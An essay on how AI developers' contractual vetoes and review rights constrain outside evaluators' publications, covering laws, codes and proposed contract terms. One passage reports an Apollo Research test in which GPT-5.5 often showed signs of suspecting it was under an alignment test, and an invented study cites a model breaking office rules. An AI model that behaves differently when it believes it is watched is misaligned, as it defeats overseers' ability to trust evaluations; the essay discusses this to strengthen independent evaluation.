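Suppose a developer would gain £10 million in new business from a favourable study of its model and lose £30 million from an unfavourable one. It puts the chance of an unfavourable result at p. If it can't block the paper, its expected gain in millions of pounds is

10 × (1 − p) − 30 × p = 10 − 40p,

which is positive only if p is below 25%. With a veto it can bury a bad result and lose nothing, so it may as well agree whatever it expects the researchers to find.

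If developers had no veto over publication, those that refused access would tend to be the ones with the most reason to worry, and their models are the ones outsiders most need to examine.

Some companies accept terms that don't let them veto publication. Anthropic gave METR more access in October 2026 while giving up its right to block reports, and companies still sponsor research at universities that give them 30 to 90 days' notice before publication. But these examples include only companies that agreed, and there is no record of which others would have refused.

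A veto can also prevent studies, because some researchers won't accept one. *Data use agreements, and university research policies regarding restrictions on publication*, a blog post from March 2021, describes how its author had already turned down data more than once that year because the organisations offering it wanted publication restrictions that conflicted with Stanford's research policies.

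Developers also have more reason to agree if refusing makes them look bad. Suppose everyone knows which developers researchers have approached, and a refusal costs a developer £5 million because customers treat it as a bad sign. The developer now prefers the study if 10 − 40p is greater than −5, or p is below 37.5%, so some of the worried developers would agree. In the extreme case, which economists call unravelling, the safest companies agree, which makes refusal look worse for the rest, so the next safest agree, until only the worst refuse. This pressure depends on readers knowing who refused, and METR removed it in its 2026 pilot by promising developers a silent exit.

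### Ten studies or six

The number of studies matters less than what the public learns from them. Suppose that ten developers each sell a model, that five of the models have a serious safety problem, and that researchers always reach the right answer. All ten developers agree to a study if they have a veto, but only six agree if they don't. What gets published depends on how often developers use the veto and on which of them refuse:

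| Terms | Assumption | Unfavourable papers | Favourable papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto, ten studies | Developers block one of the five unfavourable papers | 4 | 5 |
| Veto, ten studies | Developers block four of the five | 1 | 5 |
| No veto, six studies | Refusals have nothing to do with the results | 3 | 3 |
| No veto, six studies | Four of the five developers with a problem refuse | 1 | 5 |

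The public learns of the most unfavourable results when developers have a veto but hardly ever use it. If developers block a share b of the five unfavourable papers, 5 × (1 − b) are published, which is fewer than three once b is above 40%. Above that share, the public is better off with six studies that nobody can block, provided that refusals to grant access are unrelated to the results. If the worst developers are the ones that refuse, the public is better off with the veto unless developers block more than 80% of the unfavourable papers.

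Nobody knows b for AI developers. The medical studies don't provide an estimate because they could not establish how many of the missing papers a company had stopped.

In two of the outcomes, readers see one unfavourable paper and five favourable ones, but the veto has a real advantage over refused access. Under the veto, researchers have examined all ten models and told the developers about five problems, which the developers may quietly fix. Where four developers refused access, perhaps nobody outside those companies has examined their models. However, a developer could get the same benefit by paying consultants to test its model privately, and then nobody would mistake the work for independent research.

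The example is also kind to the veto because it leaves out papers that researchers soften to get them approved.

A legal penalty for refusing could do much more than bad publicity to make developers grant access. A developer certain of an unfavourable result expects to lose £30 million from the study, so a fine larger than that would make even this developer agree. Drug companies are already in a somewhat similar position because regulators generally won't approve a new drug without clinical trials. A company therefore can't avoid bad results by refusing to have its drug tested.

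### *Stanford v. Sullivan*

Courts in the United States have occasionally sided with researchers. Judge Greene (1991), in *Board of Tr. of Leland Stanford Un. v. Sullivan*, struck down a clause that let a government agency block scientific papers. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute had offered two institutions about $1.5 million each for five years of research on an artificial heart. Researchers had to give 45 days' notice before publishing preliminary findings. If the contracting officer objected, the researchers could file a claim, which the officer had another 60 days to decide. After that, their only recourse was to sue.

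Stanford objected to the clause and negotiated for two months. At the end of August 1990 the institute withdrew the contract, and a week later it gave the work to St. Louis University Medical Center, which apparently had no objection. So a university that is alone in refusing a clause may lose the project without getting the clause removed.

Stanford sued, and Greene ruled that the clause violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The clause allowed the officer to block findings that might lead to "erroneous conclusions" dangerous to public health, or that might have "adverse effects" on the agency. Greene asked who would decide that a conclusion was wrong, and whether an adverse effect included damage to the agency's reputation. He thought standards this vague would lead a prudent university to publish only what the officer had cleared. He ordered the government to give Stanford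 the contract without the clause.

The contract also barred researchers from disclosing proprietary information or personal information about patients, and Stanford did not contest either restriction. It objected instead to an official's power over findings that contained no secrets. OpenAI's publication clause gives the company the same power.

The ruling doesn't help a team that signs such a clause with OpenAI, because the First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies. A developer may generally decide who sees its property and on what terms, and courts enforce private promises of silence. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media*, decided three months before Greene's ruling, two newspapers had promised a source anonymity and then printed his name. The US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not protect them from his claim for damages.

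Even for government contracts, the Stanford ruling has limited force because it came from a trial court, whose decisions don't bind other courts. In February 2002 the Defense Department issued a draft that would have required researchers to get its approval before publishing findings from any unclassified research it sponsored, according to Hogan Lovells (2003). The department backed down after academics objected. The ruling would still be a useful precedent if an American agency hired a university to test AI models and reserved the right to approve the paper.

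### Making private vetoes unenforceable

A legislature could do for private contracts what Greene did for a government one. California has only given advice. UC Davis' *State Resolution 66* quotes a state resolution advising academic institutions not to sign agreements that require an outsider's permission to publish research. The resolution makes an exception for proprietary information whose release would reduce the research's commercial value to the sponsor, unless the research affects "the public health or welfare". A paper showing that a widely sold model breaks safety rules would arguably affect public welfare, so a developer couldn't use commercial harm to justify a veto. The university suggests that its contract officers cite the resolution when a sponsor insists on prior approval.

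In the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016, Congress voided any term in a standard contract that stops customers from posting honest reviews, while still letting companies protect trade secrets. The Act doesn't cover negotiated terms, so it wouldn't apply to a typical research agreement for access to weights. But it shows that a law can protect criticism of a product without exposing the maker's secrets.

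A similar law for AI research would leave developers free to refuse access. In the example of the ten developers, it would reduce the number of studies from ten to six. If the law also required developers to grant access, all ten studies would take place and the public would learn about all five problems.

Compulsory access alone doesn't guarantee publication either. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications and technology, reports that commenters urged the government to make it easier for outsiders to get appropriate access to AI systems. One commenter was ARC, the research centre from which METR grew. It pointed to the New York Federal Reserve, which places a team inside every major bank in the city. Those teams see a great deal, but American law keeps bank examiners' reports confidential. If a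 government placed inspectors inside AI developers on the same terms, the public would not be able to read their findings.

According to NTIA, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models recommended mandated access, but wanted it "mediated by provider consent". If consent means the developer can refuse, the mandate doesn't solve the bargaining problem.

### Platform data in the European Union

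The European Union has gone furthest in combining compulsory access with freedom to publish, though for social media and search engines, not model weights. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act lets approved researchers obtain internal data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. The research must concern risks to society, such as harm to children or elections, or the platform's measures against those risks.

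A researcher applies to a national regulator, which decides whether the project qualifies and then orders the platform to provide the data. The European Commission set out the detailed procedure in a delegated act (secondary rules), which it adopted in July 2025 and which took effect that October. The regulator has 80 working days to decide on an application. It also chooses how researchers will get the data and can require a secure enclave for sensitive material.

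The platform has 15 days to ask for changes to the order if it says that it doesn't have the data or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information, "in particular trade secrets". It must propose another way to meet the request, and the regulator decides. According to the Act's preamble, a platform's commercial interests should not lead to a refusal of data needed for the research. Under King and Persily's plan, by contrast, a company could intervene to protect its "competitive standing".

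To qualify, researchers must promise to make their results public, free of charge, within a reasonable time. The Act makes that duty subject to the rights and interests of the platform's users, but not to those of the platform. Neither the Act nor the delegated act gives the platform a right to approve the paper. The platform can argue about trade secrets before the researchers have results, when it can't yet know which data will embarrass it.

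Researchers must still respect confidentiality, so a platform could claim after publication that a paper had given away a secret. But the platform would have to explain why it hadn't raised the problem when it had 15 days to do so.

These rules are also backed by penalties, whereas Social Science One had none to use when Facebook was late with its data. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million for several breaches of the Act, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. Access to public data falls under a related but separate rule, so the fine is little evidence of how the newer procedure for internal data will work.

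A comparable law for AI weights would need changes because, as with King and Persily's plan, researchers might come across secrets that nobody could remove in advance. Eighty working days (16 weeks) is also longer than some models stay at the front of the field. The regulator could still settle most questions about secrecy before the experiments began, and the developer would have no right of approval at the end.

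### The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks to public health, safety or society. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, or in some other way. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the rules on outside evaluators.

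Signatories must normally have independent external evaluators test a model for systemic risks. They may skip this step if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they looked for qualified evaluators early enough and found none. The second exception could become a loophole, since the developer judges who is qualified.

The Code also requires developers that sign it to give some independent evaluators free access to models already on the market, including versions with the fewest safeguards. A developer must not retaliate against these evaluators for publishing, as long as they behave responsibly and follow the developer's procedure for disclosing flaws. That procedure may not let the developer delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings. A longer delay is allowed only in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially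 increase a systemic risk.

This is close to coordinated disclosure, with a limit of about six weeks instead of the usual 90 days. Several of the largest developers have agreed to a fixed deadline, which undercuts the claim that no serious developer would accept one.

However, the 30-day limit might not protect the team in the invented case. A developer can meet its duty to these evaluators by letting them send questions to the model over the internet, but the team needed to suppress a pattern in the model's activations. The limit is also part of the Code's provisions on monitoring models after release, so it doesn't clearly cover an evaluator whom the developer hires under a separate contract before launch, when the developer has the most to lose from bad news.

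The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, has been working on which evaluators should count as independent. The Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to an online workshop, planned for mid-July, on how qualified and independent developers' external evaluators should be. The call doesn't mention publication rights. It would be odd to define independence without addressing them, because an evaluator with no financial ties to a developer still depends on it if the developer can block the report.

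The Commission can also evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and it can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large developer, that would easily outweigh the £30 million loss in the earlier example. But the experts would work for the regulator, and the AI Act obliges the people who enforce it to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, so the experts would not be free to write up whatever they found interesting, as a university team is.

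### Whistleblowers and outside researchers in California

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, overrides some confidentiality agreements, but only for a developer's own staff. The developers of the most advanced models may not use a contract to stop certain employees from reporting a catastrophic risk, or punish them for doing so. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

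The protection covers employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A university researcher with access to the weights isn't an employee of the developer, and the six METR researchers who work in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic laptops apparently aren't either. SB 1047, an earlier bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have also protected contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on such risks.

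SB 53 doesn't give even employees a right to publish. It protects their reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities and to people inside the company with the power to act. If the developer in the invented case suppressed the paper, the law would protect a member of its safety staff who reported this to the attorney general only if that person had reasonable cause to believe that the company had broken the law or was creating a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A model that breaks office rules in 15% of tasks probably wouldn't meet that standard.

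SB 53 requires a large developer releasing a new frontier model to publish a report that includes how far third-party evaluators were involved. The developer may remove trade secrets and material that would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without giving the secret away. The public should therefore learn that outsiders tested the model, but not necessarily that they wanted to say something the developer didn't like.

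Researchers who test models as ordinary customers face other legal risks. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reviewed the policies of seven leading developers and found that none fully protected such work. Companies' terms of service often forbade it, and researchers risked losing their accounts or facing legal action. A safe harbour would remove those risks for good-faith research. It wouldn't give researchers access to weights, but it would let them publish some results without a developer's invitation.

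### What the White House accord's auditors may publish

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The six American companies are about to hire outside auditors under the accord, which leaves publication to the companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding.

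Each company promised to monitor its models, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, and hire an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether it all works. The auditor's reports go to an independent committee of the company's board, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). None of the commitments it details gives the auditor a right to publish or requires the company to publish. The accord's stated aim is to give customers and the public confidence in the technology, but it promises the public nothing beyond being told that an audit exists.

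What an auditor may publish will therefore depend on its contract with the company. The accord would allow one developer to let its auditor publish everything except trade secrets, and another to share the report only with its board unless the findings were favourable.

The December deadlines don't change this. In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, Stan (2026) writes that the companies are to form their internal teams and hire their auditors by 31 December, but there is no date by which the auditors must finish. The companies also agreed to announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by the same day, but made no such promise about the audit results.

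Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define independence or specify who is qualified to do the work. Desai's firm sells assurance services of this kind and would benefit from stricter rules, but the criticism is sound. A developer could hire a firm that had helped design its controls, or limit the audit to subjects where it expected to do well. Desai wants auditors to be free to report unfavourable findings, and wants their reports to state what they examined and what they left out.

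The record of earlier voluntary promises is not very encouraging. In July 2023 many leading AI companies pledged at the White House to encourage outsiders to find and report problems with their systems. More than a year later, Stanford HAI judged that they had kept the pledge unevenly. The government has been secretive too. In August 2026 the administration agreed with the companies on a voluntary framework for reviewing their most advanced models, and Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish it. Outsiders couldn't see which models the framework covered or what thresholds applied.

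The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the accord's commitments into law over time. Congress could then require each auditor to publish its conclusions and the scope of its work, with a limited exception for secrets, much as company law requires auditors of listed companies to publish an opinion on the accounts. Until Congress does so, a researcher or auditor who wants the right to publish unfavorable findings in the United States has to get it into the contract.

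## Contract terms that guard against censorship

*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish, out of concern that findings could reveal trade secrets. Two days after the report, however, Anthropic announced that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments.

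Ten terms would address most of the abuses that researchers have faced in other fields. A developer could get around almost any one of them, so they work best together.

### Limits on what the developer may object to

A closed list of grounds lets the developer object only to passages in categories the contract names. The developer then can't block a paper just because it dislikes the conclusion. Anthropic's October 2026 terms with METR include such a list.

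The list fails if any category is as vague as "security" or "anything learned through access". For the invented study, a tighter list might contain the weights and raw activations, design details that the developer marked as confidential when it supplied them, personal data, and working instructions for causing serious harm. The contract should add that figures on the model's behavior, and the team's conclusions from them, are never protected.

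SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, withholds hazardous material from publication if it appears in a reference set called BioTIER, or after consulting academics, civil society and governments. It does not let developers redact results to hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding.

A short list may leave out a real secret that nobody foresaw, so the contract could let the developer ask an outsider to protect an extra item, as long as the item isn't a finding about the model.

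A contract that requires written reasons for each redaction discourages a developer from striking out four pages as "commercially sensitive". American freedom-of-information law similarly requires an agency that blacks out part of a document to mark, normally, how much it has removed and which legal exemption applies. But officials and companies can both learn to give stock phrases as reasons, so the contract should require the developer to explain what a competitor or attacker could do with the particular words it wants removed. If the explanation is itself secret, the developer can give it to the researchers in confidence.

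*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving audited companies set opportunities to correct factual errors and respond to preliminary conclusions. Where appropriate, the final record would include the company's response, so that readers could see what it objected to and what the auditors did about it. A company may hesitate to make a weak objection if it knows that its customers will read it.

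Under presumed consent, a developer that doesn't reply by the deadline has agreed to publication, so it can't block a paper by ignoring it. University contracts and the EU Code of Practice already set deadlines, but a badly drafted deadline is easy to evade. If the review period restarted after every query, as it does at ONS, a developer could delay publication indefinitely by sending a question on the 29th day of each 30-day period. The period should run from the day the draft arrives and never restart. If the team later adds material, only the new passages should get a fresh period.

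Presumed consent is also risky for the developer, because the only person who recognises a secret may be on holiday. Naming two recipients and sending a reminder a week before the deadline would make it much less likely that a secret is missed.

### Who reviews and who decides

Staff who manage a company's public image should not also check papers for confidential information, because they could claim that material is confidential when their real concern is bad press. For this reason, it mattered that OpenAI's communications staff had to approve one of METR's reports.

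Companies that plan to merge have a similar problem, because they need to inspect each other's secrets while they are still competitors. They often use a "clean team", whose members see the confidential information but stay out of decisions in which it would give them a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues suggest the same arrangement for auditors, and it would also suit a developer's reviewers. One engineer and one lawyer could read the draft and keep it confidential. The communications staff would get the final text a week before publication, so they could prepare a reply but not change the paper.

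Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the two reviewers had shared the draft with anyone else. Both may report to the same executive as the head of communications, and an engineer who built the model may be as sensitive to criticism of it as a press officer. A contract that names separate reviewers therefore also needs a closed list of permitted objections, so that a reviewer under pressure has few grounds for demanding changes.

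The contract should name an outsider to rule on disagreements about whether a passage is confidential. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes two such bodies for a future system of licensed AI evaluators. An arbitration authority would make final decisions about what information a company must hand over. A panel of evaluators who had no part in the original work would review disputed findings, and a common fund would pay for the review. The idea comes from British financial regulation, in which the regulator can order an independent expert to review a firm and make the firm pay. Disputes the panel didn't resolve would stay visible in the record.

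No such fund exists for a university team, but a contract can name one arbiter and a deputy. It should name them before the work starts, because the parties are unlikely to agree on anyone once they are in a dispute. The arbiter should rule only on whether a passage contains protected information. If the developer thinks the experiment was flawed, it can publish a reply, and other scientists can judge who is right.

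An arbiter may favour the developer, which is likely to need an arbiter again, while a given research team may never need another. It would help if the university chose the arbiter from a short list that both sides had accepted and the developer paid the fee in advance, whatever the outcome. If the arbiter misses the deadline, the disputed passage should stay out of the paper until the arbiter decides, because nobody can take back a published secret, and the paper should state that a decision is pending. The developer would gain something by stalling, but it could only hold back details, because it can't object to what the paper reports about the model's behaviour.

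### What readers can see

A paper can lose its best evidence without any sign in the text. METR has stated publicly whether redactions affected its conclusions, and SecureBio promises to do the same.

Such a statement is still the researchers' own opinion, and a team that wants to stay on good terms with the developer will be tempted to write that nothing important is missing. Saying only that something important is missing isn't much use either, because readers can't tell whether the hidden evidence makes the model look better or worse. The statement should give the number of redactions, the category of each and the direction of any effect, and the developer must have no right to edit it.

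Public registration protects against a whole study disappearing. In medicine, since 2005, the journals of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) have required researchers to register a clinical trial before they enrol the first patient. A company can still try to withhold the results, but the register shows that the trial began. If the five developers in the earlier example had registered their studies, readers would have seen five entries and four results, and could have asked about the missing result.

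Several proposals for AI recommend a slightly different measure, preregistration, in which researchers fix their questions and methods before they know the results. The team behind the 2020 election study did this. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to record a plan before testing and to justify any later change. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls preregistration best practice and extends it to draft reports, which evaluators would write and approve before setting up the model. These measures can expose the withdrawal of a study only if the public knows that the study exists.

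If the full plan were public, the developer might train its model on the test questions, or competitors might learn of an unreleased product. The register could instead list the names, general subject and expected publication date, and keep the detailed plan sealed until then. For a secret model, the entry could appear at launch or after six months, whichever came first.

Even a good register shows that a paper is missing but not why, and the team may have lost interest. The contract should therefore let the researchers announce that the developer withdrew. It should also let them publish results they hadn't planned for, since the developer could otherwise object to any unexpected result. Kalkar and colleagues recommend that reports distinguish planned tests from exploratory ones, which seems a sufficient safeguard.

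Finally, readers need to know what the developer was entitled to do, even if it never did it. The ICMJE advises authors to avoid agreements that interfere with their access to the data or their freedom to publish. It also asks them to describe the sponsor's role, including any part in the decision to submit the paper. A journal may require authors to show it the agreement in confidence.

The American Economic Association's disclosure policy requires each author who submits to one of its journals to disclose whether another party had the right to review the paper before it circulated. Authors must disclose this right even if it wasn't used, which is sensible given the risk of self-censorship.

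But the association's question has a yes-or-no answer, which doesn't distinguish a sponsor with 30 days to comment from one with a veto. Trust fell sharply in Barrios and colleagues' survey when a data provider had a right to review, so a developer with modest rights has good reason to want them described exactly. The simplest way to do this is to print the review clause in the paper.

Disclosure rules need someone to enforce them, and much AI research never reaches a journal that could do so. Brundage and colleagues report that AI companies usually negotiate a separate confidential contract for each assessment, and that the public sometimes doesn't learn the evaluator's name. If contracts used standard terms, a paper could identify its contract in one line. That line would fit in a reporting template such as the one in *Audit Cards* (2025), which covers an AI audit's context as well as its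 technical methods.

### Danger and retaliation

An exception for urgent danger would let researchers in Nancy Olivieri's position warn people before a notice period ends.

It is hard to set the threshold for an exception to the notice period. The exception would hardly ever apply if the threshold were as high as California's for a catastrophic risk, but the notice period would have no effect if any safety concern were enough. A reasonable test would be whether the researchers have good grounds to believe that someone will be seriously harmed before the period ends.

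A warning can also do damage if the researchers are mistaken or if it helps an attacker. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* suggests giving different audiences different amounts of detail. Evaluators could securely send the developer or a government institute a method for defeating a model's safeguards, and tell the public only what it needs to understand the result. If a model already being sold recommended dangerous doses of a medicine, the public warning could name the model and the medicine but leave out the prompts. Researchers should tell the developer at the same time, so that it can reply or switch the feature off.

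The last of the ten terms forbids the developer from punishing researchers by cutting off access. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), clear access rights make a developer less likely to restrict access during a review or to stop evaluators from following up a worrying result. These rights protect the current study, but later studies are harder to protect because a developer can always claim that it preferred another team, and researchers can rarely prove otherwise.

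A contract can better protect researchers by granting access for a fixed period, such as two years, and including any model the developer launches during that period. The developer could end access early only for a breach listed in the contract. After that, the main protection is the developer's concern for its reputation. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses them information without adequate justification, as financial auditors do. Readers could treat an unexplained refusal to renew access the same way, though most would never hear about it.

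### What current AI proposals ask for

Four recent documents show how far such terms have spread to AI. Two are the international network's guidance and OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). The third, *Frontier AI Auditing*, is a long-term plan for outside audits of leading developers. The fourth, AEF-1, is a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. It sets minimum conditions for access, resources, analytic autonomy and openness about methods (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, 2026). SecureBio helped to write AEF-1 and has published how it applies the standard.

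| | Brundage and colleagues | AEF-1, as SecureBio applies it | International network | OpenAI's playbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's part before publication | Corrects errors and responds to draft conclusions | Points out confidential business information | No rule | No rule |
| Limit on the developer's influence | No undue influence on conclusions | No redaction of unfavourable findings | No rule | No rule |
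| Unresolved disputes | Arbitration | No procedure | No rule | No rule |
| Plan fixed before results | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes | Not mentioned |
| What evaluators disclose | Financial ties and terms of engagement | Funding, conflicts of interest and the effect of redactions | Methods and settings | Methods, settings and checks on validity |

The first two would protect researchers much better than the last two, but even together they would not be enough as a contract. A developer could accept both and still argue for months about what is confidential, unless the parties added a deadline and named an arbiter.

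The network and OpenAI set out to improve testing, so they understandably do not address publication rights. The omission matters because OpenAI hopes its recommendations will inform national and international standards. A standard that covered only test methods would let a developer veto a report that met every requirement.

Good reporting rules can still make censorship more awkward. In its playbook, OpenAI asks evaluators to explain how they checked whether the model knew it was being tested, and how this affected their interpretation. In one example, Apollo Research put GPT-5.5 in a situation where high scores might lead the developer to remove abilities from the model or block its release. The model answered correctly anyway, but in 52% of those samples and none of the comparison samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected an alignment test. OpenAI argues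 that readers benefit from seeing both the reassuring result and the reason to be cautious about it.

The hypothetical team's 3% and 15% figures serve the same purpose. A developer that endorsed the playbook would struggle to justify showing readers only the 3%. But the developer could point out that the playbook leaves open how outsiders should test for misalignment, which is close to what the team was studying.

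### The invented paper under a full set of terms

Suppose the invented team's contract contains all ten terms. The developer has 30 days to read the paper and must make any objection within the first 14. It can appeal to an arbiter, who then has 14 days to decide, so the appeal fits within the notice period.

| Date in 2027 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 January | The parties sign, and a public register lists the study with its plan sealed |
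| 18 January | The experiments begin |
| 8 February | The team finds the pattern, which it hadn't planned to look for, and logs the new experiments as exploratory |
| 1 March | The draft goes to one engineer and one lawyer at the developer |
| 11 March | The developer makes two written objections |
| 15 March | The team accepts one and rejects the other, and the developer appeals |
| 23 March | The arbiter rules for the team |
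| 24 March | The developer's communications staff receive the final text |
| 31 March | The paper appears |

The first objection concerns two sentences about an unpublished feature of the model's design. The developer marked this information as confidential in January, and it would show a competitor how to copy the feature. The objection is valid, so the team deletes the sentences, which doesn't change either percentage, and notes the deletion.

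In the second objection, the developer asks the team to weaken its conclusion about the safety tests to say that the tests "may not capture all aspects of real use". Since the contract doesn't allow objections to conclusions, the developer argues that the original sentence amounts to instructions for causing harm, because it would encourage attackers to look for weaknesses. The arbiter finds that the sentence contains no instructions, so the team can keep it.

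If the list had included "accuracy", the arbiter would have had to decide whether the tests were misleading. That could have required months of new experiments, with the paper on hold. Instead, the developer publishes a reply on 31 March, arguing that the thousand clerical tasks were harder than its customers' normal work. The developer may be right, and readers can now compare its reply with the paper.

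The paper ends with a notice: "The developer had 30 days to read this paper and could remove only the kinds of information listed in our contract. It removed two sentences about the model's design, which do not affect the results. It also asked us to soften a conclusion, and we declined."

### Pressures that no clause removes

A contract can require the developer to make all requests about a draft in writing, but informal pressure can still influence the researchers. For example, an executive at the developer might phone the lead researcher, say she hopes they can work together on the next model, and mention that some colleagues were upset by one sentence. Even though she makes no threat, the call could influence what he publishes. He might also soften the sentence before anyone at the developer reads the draft, leaving no objection to record.

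The dependence behind such a call goes beyond any one contract. Adan and colleagues studied twelve African AI evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and found that evaluators who designed their own tests, but didn't control the computing power, data, funding or model access they relied on, never had more than partial independence. This is partly true by definition, because the framework counts control over future work as part of independence. But the definition is reasonable, since researchers who need a company's permission to continue have a reason to please it.

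Money creates a similar problem, even when the fee doesn't depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that a basic audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000. An evaluation firm with annual fees of $2 million that carried out one such audit for $500,000 would get

$500,000 / $2,000,000 = 25%

of its income from one developer. In other kinds of auditing, regulators and professional bodies typically start to worry at 10% or 15%. Brundage and colleagues suspect that AI may need a higher limit because there are so few leading developers to audit. An unpaid university team avoids this problem, but not the need for access.

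Friendships can also affect an evaluator's independence. Kalkar and colleagues point out that evaluators and developers' staff often share social circles and ideas about which AI risks matter. It is easier for an evaluator to sell shares in a company than to set aside a relationship with a former colleague who trained the model. Longer breaks between working for a developer and auditing it would help, but they would also exclude some of the few people who can do the work.

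The developer can also refuse to sign, or agree to less than it promised. In September 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to give outside evaluators the same level of access as employees. In November the company signed agreements with four assessors for a first phase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but judged that the agreements fell short of the pledge.

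A team that can't get all ten terms would lose fairly little by giving up the rule about separate reviewers, since it would struggle to check whether the developer was obeying it. It should keep the right to print the review clause in its paper over any other term, because readers who know which protections are missing can take that into account.
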